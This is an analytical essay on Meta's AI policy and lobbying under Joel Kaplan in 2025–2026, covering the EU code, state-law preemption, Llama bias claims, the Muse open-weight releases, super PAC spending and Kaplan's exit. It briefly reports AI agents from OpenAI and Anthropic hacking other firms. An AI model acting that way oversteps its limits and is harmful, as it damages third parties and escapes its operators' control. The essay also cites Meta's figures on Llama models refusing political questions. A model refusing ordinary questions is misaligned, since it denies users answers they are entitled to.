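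The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but Virkkunen did not say which companies had received them, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Meta may well have received one. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic were reported to be under investigation after their AI agents had hacked other firms, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Both had come under scrutiny despite signing the code, while Meta has so far faced no publicly known penalty for refusing to sign it.

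In July 2026 Meta did sign a different European code, on labelling AI-generated images, video, audio and text. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, presented this as a continuation of work that Meta had begun in February 2024, under Clegg, and warned against showing users too many labels. Google had given a similar warning when it signed a few days earlier. PPC Land (2026) was right to call the apparent reversal "narrower than it looks", because the labelling code does not cover how a developer trains a model or manages its risks.

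The Commission's supervision of Meta's AI has also grown in ways that do not depend on Meta signing anything. Rijo's *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (2026) explains that the AI Office has directly supervised AI features built into very large platforms, including Facebook and Instagram, since the summer of 2026. The Commission has already used competition law to intervene over AI on WhatsApp. Meta had banned rival AI assistants from the service and then let them back for a fee. In June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access while an investigation continued, according to Digital Journal's *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reported that the order can last up to three years.

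### Kaplan's argument in Washington

In an autumn 2025 conversation with Nick Johnston, the publisher of Axios, Kaplan gave his fullest account of what Meta wanted from American policy. Meta paid for the piece, Axios' *Inside the AI race*, and the questions were friendly, so it is best read as Meta's statement of its case.

He said that anyone trying to build "superintelligence", AI far more capable than people, needs computing power, energy, talent and data, and that government policy affects access to all of them. He described China as the rival, saying it would invest a trillion dollars by 2030 and that its government would clear obstacles for its companies. He said the United States was ahead, "but we're not leading by much", and called the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a strong open model at the beginning of the year a wake-up call.

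In the United States, Kaplan's concern was state regulation. He said state legislators had introduced "something like 1100" bills on AI in 2025, which would create a patchwork of rules that companies would struggle to follow. He wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead, because of AI's importance to the economy and national security. The figure overstates the problem, because most bills never become law. But a developer cannot easily offer a different model in each state, so even a few conflicting laws could be a burden.

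Kaplan accepted that politicians had reasonable worries about safety, especially about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. He pointed to the safety frameworks that Meta and other companies had published. Signatories to the European code must adopt a similar framework, but they must also show it to a regulator and keep to it. Kaplan therefore seems to object less to managing severe risks than to letting the EU supervise how Meta does it.

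Very little of this was new. Clegg had also presented AI as a contest with China in his November 2024 article, and Zuckerberg had listed data centres and energy as needs before Kaplan took over. OpenAI and Google were making similar arguments. But Kaplan now put less emphasis on open models. Clegg had based his whole case on them, and Kaplan had recommended them to Europe in February, but in the Axios conversation he mentioned open source only when describing DeepSeek.

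### The AI Action Plan and state laws

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, five days after Kaplan rejected the European code. Kaplan later praised the plan for removing obstacles to investment in energy, power lines and access to data. The plan proposed faster permits for data centres and told federal agencies to encourage open-weight models. It also advised them to consider how strictly a state regulated AI before giving that state money for AI projects. It supported open models on the grounds that they could become global standards and ought to reflect American values. Clegg had made almost exactly the same argument for Meta eight months earlier.

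That resemblance is weak evidence of Meta's influence and even weaker evidence of Kaplan's. The administration received more than 10,000 responses when it asked the public for ideas. OpenAI and Google used theirs to ask for preemption, meaning federal rules that would override state laws.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were urging the Senate to keep the provision. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, publicly opposed it as too blunt. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. An attempt to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill failed in December, and Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.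 Meta had meanwhile begun to fund super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, to influence state legislative races.

Under Clegg, Meta had fought state bills one at a time, as it did with SB 1047 in California. Asking Congress to block them all was a much larger demand. But a different head of global affairs would very likely have made it too, because it became realistic only when Republicans controlled both Congress and the White House, and Meta's biggest competitors made the same demand at the same time.

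### Political bias in Llama

Another of Meta's new positions fits Kaplan's history better. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, Meta wrote that all leading language models had historically leaned left on disputed political and social topics, and it blamed the training data available on the internet. It said Llama 4 refused to answer fewer than 2% of questions on such topics, compared with 7% for the earlier Llama 3.3. Meta also said the new model gave answers with a strong political lean about half as often as Llama 3.3, at a rate comparable to that of xAI's Grok. Meta ran these tests itself, on questions it chose. They measured how often the model took a side or declined to answer, but not whether its answers were factually accurate.

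Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely said he took part in the attack on the Capitol. Kaplan apologised to him publicly. They settled in August, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI, becoming its best-known adviser on the subject. Meta might never have sought his advice if he hadn't sued, but it could have corrected the error and paid him without giving a partisan campaigner a part in improving the product.

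Kaplan's influence is plausible because Meta had not promoted earlier Llama models as politically balanced, and he had spent years warning colleagues about unfairness to conservatives on Facebook. But Meta also had a commercial reason. The AI Action Plan said the government should buy language models only from developers that kept them free of ideological bias. OpenAI and Anthropic, which also wanted government customers, published tests of their own models' political balance that autumn.

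### What Meta gained from the administration

In late August 2025 Platformer listed what Meta had received since Trump's inauguration. On his first day Trump signed an order against officials pressing platforms to remove posts, a practice Zuckerberg had complained about under Biden. In February he threatened to retaliate against countries that imposed special taxes or heavy fines on American technology companies. India, New Zealand and Canada dropped such taxes by the end of June. The State Department said it would refuse visas to foreign officials who restricted Americans' speech online, and the administration was considering sanctions on the EU officials who had carried out the Digital Services Act.

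Most of these measures helped every large American platform, as Platformer acknowledged, and none was specifically about AI. The clearest sign of Meta's own influence came when Trump threatened new tariffs over digital taxes a few days after Zuckerberg raised the subject with him at the White House, where they also discussed AI and European regulation. Kaplan's office may have done preparatory work, but Zuckerberg made the request himself.

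The European Commission has continued to act against Meta despite American pressure. On 3 December 2026, it preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from fraudulent advertisements, some of which used AI-generated images of public figures (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

The administration also did not give Meta what it may have wanted most in early 2025, a settlement of the Federal Trade Commission's case over Instagram and WhatsApp. Zuckerberg sought one, but the case went to trial on 14 April. The agency also opened an investigation into "censorship" by Meta and other platforms. Meta won the antitrust case that November, when Judge James Boasberg ruled that the agency had failed to prove that the company held a monopoly.

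## Open models, election money and Kaplan's departure in 2026

A week after the AI Action Plan endorsed open-weight models, Zuckerberg qualified Meta's commitment to releasing its own. In a public letter on "personal superintelligence" dated 30 July 2025, he wrote that such powerful AI would raise new safety problems and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". A year earlier he had presented open release as the safer course.

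### Which Muse models Meta opened

By then, Meta had begun to rebuild its AI research around a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, the former head of Scale AI. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* announced the launch of the division's first model on 8 April 2026. Unlike the Llama models, Muse Spark was closed.

On 24 July, Meta joined more than 200 companies and organisations in signing Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to American policymakers. The signatories made much the same case as Zuckerberg and Clegg had in 2024. They acknowledged the risks of open release, but said that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and not to confuse distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, with theft.

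OpenAI and Google signed the letter even though they keep their best models closed, and Anthropic did not sign. Signing evidently did not commit a company to opening a leading model, so the letter is weak evidence of what Meta intended for Muse.

On 10 August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of open-weight models distilled from Muse Spark and small enough to run on a laptop. Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day, arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. In *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, Nolan (2026) reported that Zuckerberg opposed restricting access to foreign open models and wanted Washington to help American ones compete, for example by reducing their disadvantages in training data. Meta also promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, then the most advanced model it offered. Nolan suggested that the company hoped to regain momentum after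 falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and that openness would give it a political argument for government support.

Meta kept the promise about nine weeks later, on 15 October, when it released the weights of a model it called Muse Spark Open. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this was the promised model. It has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion at a time, and it can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Meta gave it extra safety training because people who download a model do not get the filters a company can put around its own copy.

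Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, agreed that Muse Spark Open was the strongest American open model "by quite some margin", though behind Chinese models released in July and August. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, had also signed the July letter. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that Amazon's Ergo had overtaken Muse Spark Open by early December.

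Lambert was much less happy with the licence. Products that use the model must display the words "Built with Muse", and users must accept a list of forbidden uses. A company that earns more than $20 million a month across all its business needs a separate agreement with Meta before it can build the model into a product. Llama's licence required only the very largest companies to get permission, so the new rule affects many more. The conditions also cover the model's outputs, which leaves it unclear whether developers can safely use them to train other models. Less than three months earlier, Meta had signed a letter defending that technique. Lambert expects many developers to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

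Muse Spark 1.2 was also no longer Meta's best model when the company opened it. Meta already had Muse Spark 1.3, and three days earlier it had launched two models that it described in *Muse Wonder* (2026) as its most capable. Developers can use Muse Wonder through Meta's servers, and subscribers to Meta's programming tool, Muse Code, can use the stronger Muse Wonder Full. Lambert ranked them behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and about level with the best from OpenAI and Google. Both Wonder models are closed, and Meta would not say whether it would open either. Wang told Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, "We're still committed to open source."

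Meta gave away its flagship model in 2024, but in 2026 it sold access to its best model and gave away an older one and some smaller ones. Zuckerberg's argument that giving away its top model cost Meta little is harder to make now that the company sells subscriptions. The change also brought Meta's approach closer to that of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Neither Nolan nor Fried mentions Kaplan. In their accounts, Zuckerberg argues for openness and Wang is responsible for the models. Kaplan's office would normally lobby for the policies that the letter and the essay requested, and it may have helped write both documents. But Zuckerberg himself had announced that Meta would be more cautious about what it released, and those decisions were never the policy chief's to make.

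### The $65 million for elections

Kaplan's office is more closely connected to Meta's election spending. Congress declined to override state AI laws in July 2025, so the company still had to deal with state legislatures, and it began to spend heavily on elections to them.

Meta started with two super PACs, the American Technology Excellence Project and Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, and gave the second $20 million in 2025. In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million that year on state politicians friendly to the AI industry. This was the company's biggest election investment, according to a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Meta begins $65 million push to advance AI agenda* (2026). Meta had previously given only to presidential inaugurations and made small donations through a corporate committee. That committee gave $663,200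 to 148 current members of Congress between 2021 and 2026, about a hundredth of the new sum, and divided it almost evenly between the parties, according to contributions.fyi's *Meta Platforms, Inc.*

Meta also set up two groups, Forge the Future Project to support Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow to support Democrats. According to The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*, they started in Texas, where Meta was building three data centres and backed Republican candidates, and in at least four races for the Illinois legislature. Meta gave the American Technology Excellence Project $45 million. That and the $20 million for California make up the whole $65 million, so the two newer groups presumably got their money through one of the older ones.

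The groups backed candidates of both parties in the primaries, particularly in states that were considering AI laws or a halt to new data centres. In California they spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor. The money went to candidates who seemed likely to oppose restrictions on AI, regardless of party, although Kaplan's critics had long accused him of favouring Republicans.

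On 16 October the New York Times reported that Meta had taken back $25 million. *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) reports that the American Technology Excellence Project refunded $22 million in July and August, and the California group refunded $3 million in August. That left them with $23 million and $17 million respectively, or $40 million in all. A Meta spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and would not explain them.

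Other AI donors were retreating too. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, reportedly cancelled a planned gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, the largest of the industry's super PAC networks. Together, that network and Public First, a rival that favours stricter rules and whose donors include Anthropic's Dario Amodei, had spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular it was, mainly because of data centres and the threat to jobs. Meta may have drawn the same conclusion, or its groups may have had money left over after the primaries.

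Anastasakos does not mention Kaplan either. The best evidence that Kaplan's office was involved is a general statement on Meta's website that its head of global policy oversees contributions to candidates for state office, with help from the policy, public affairs and legal departments. Kevin Martin took that post under Kaplan. The statement does not strictly cover super PACs, which may not give money to candidates, but the people who choose which state politicians to support probably had some say in a far larger effort to elect them.

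Meta's rivals were doing the same thing, which makes it hard to credit the idea to Kaplan. Leading the Future was founded in August 2025 with money from Brockman and OpenAI's investors. Meta's federal lobbying spending also grew before Kaplan's promotion. *Meta hires bipartisan political team* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that it rose sharply in 2024, Clegg's last full year, and again in 2025, when it reached $26.29 million.

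The industry did badly in the elections on 3 November. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, as did the groups' biggest general election bet, in South Carolina. In These Times' opinion article *Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms* came to a similar conclusion about technology companies' donations to both parties. Meta had concentrated on state politics and withdrawn over a third of its money by then, so these results are a poor test of what its own spending achieved.

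### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

Meta was more willing to make AI safety promises to Washington than to Europe. On 29 September 2026, Zuckerberg and the heads of other leading technology firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they agreed to a set of safeguards and promised to police themselves. The pact is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

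Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Meta, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Meta thus accepted outside scrutiny in the United States after refusing to sign a European code that also requires it. The agreement is consistent with Kaplan's preference for federal rules, but also with the voluntary commitments Meta made to Biden under Clegg.

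On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Meta did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Meta is unlikely to have stayed away because the Call was too demanding, given what it had just accepted from the White House. The United States did not sign, and Meta may not have wanted to join an initiative that Trump's government was avoiding. Google did not sign either, although it had signed the European code that Meta rejected, so Meta's absence need not reflect Kaplan's hostility to European rules.

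### Kaplan's departure

By then, Kaplan had announced that he was leaving. Allen (2026) broke the news on 20 October, two weeks before the elections, in *Joel Kaplan leaving Meta after 15 years as policy chief*. Kaplan would stay through the elections and into 2027 to help with the handover. Zuckerberg called him a friend and said he had worked on "virtually every tough issue Meta has faced".

Cristian Dina (2026) noted in *Meta's policy chief Joel Kaplan will leave the company in 2027* that Meta did not name a successor. Two executives who took up their posts that January will share much of Kaplan's work. Dina Powell McCormick, the president and vice chairman, will add external affairs to her duties, and C.J. Mahoney, the chief legal officer, will take on some policy responsibilities. Both already have large jobs. Powell McCormick helps lead Meta Compute, which builds the company's data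 centres. Mahoney had recently led the settlement of the states' case over teenagers' safety, which could cost Meta up to $16.68 billion. Neither Allen nor Dina reports which of the two will be in charge of AI legislation.

Powell McCormick had been handling part of Meta's AI policy since her arrival. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Hires Trump Ally Powell McCormick to Drive AI Buildout* (2026) described her post as new and focused on working with governments and investors on AI. She also dealt with complaints about data centres, which became one of the most contentious AI issues of the year. So even as chief global affairs officer, Kaplan did not control all of Meta's political work on AI.

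Allen's account of Kaplan's achievements is mostly about matters other than AI. Associates praised his consistency on free expression, and Allen credits him with defending personalised advertising against regulators around the world and helping Meta build a strong relationship with Trump's incoming administration. Allen mentions AI only in connection with Powell McCormick and with Zuckerberg, who had moved his desk beside the programmers developing Muse. Newton (2026), in *Joel Kaplan leaves Meta*, was less flattering and said Kaplan had "played a leading role in pushing Meta to the right".

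*Meta shifts policy chief ahead of US midterm elections* (Hoffman, 2026) linked the announcement to the elections. Kaplan was leaving "just ahead of a projected blue wave", meaning large Democratic gains, which threatened to bring the big technology companies more scrutiny. In January 2025 Hoffman had called Kaplan the right man for the moment, and the 2026 article suggests that he would soon no longer be.

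Some of Meta's appointments support Hoffman's claim. Brian Rice, a former aide to John Kerry, became head of US government affairs earlier in 2026. Meta also hired Michael Hacker, a longtime aide to the Democratic congressman Jim Clyburn, and Nick Schmit, who had worked for Biden's commerce secretary. But four of the seven people on Hutchinson's list of recent hires and promotions, which comes from an Axios report of 31 October, have Republican backgrounds. One is Mahoney. Of the others, Pat Trueman was a senior official on Trump's 2024 campaign, Josh Raffel worked in Trump's first White House, and Tucker Bounds, the new head of communications, was a spokesman for John McCain.

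Hoffman's reading fits Mahoney and Powell McCormick least. Mahoney was Trump's deputy trade representative and played a major part in renegotiating the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada. Powell McCormick, like Kaplan, worked for Bush, and she was then a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. Trump publicly congratulated Zuckerberg on hiring her. Rudl (2026) concluded in *Die neuen Powerplayer bei Meta* that Meta was becoming only "a little" more bipartisan.

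Meta had tried a bigger change after the 2020 election, when it spent almost a year looking for a prominent Democrat to lead its lobbying team. Many of those it approached turned it down, according to Varnham O'Regan in *Meta Brings Back Republican to Top Lobbying Job*, and it gave the job back to Kevin Martin. In 2026 it has Democrats in senior posts but Republicans above them, which makes sense for a company that expects to face more Democrats in Congress and the states while Trump is still president. The elections may well explain when Kaplan announced his departure and whom Meta hired below the top, but not why his work went to two people who had served Trump.

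The Democrats made gains, as predicted. Rudl describes the result as a severe defeat for the Republicans, who were the party friendlier to AI. Many states also voted on measures against data centres, and nearly all passed. Meta expects to spend up to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, most of it for AI, and Powell McCormick will have to win over the state and local governments that decide where it can build.
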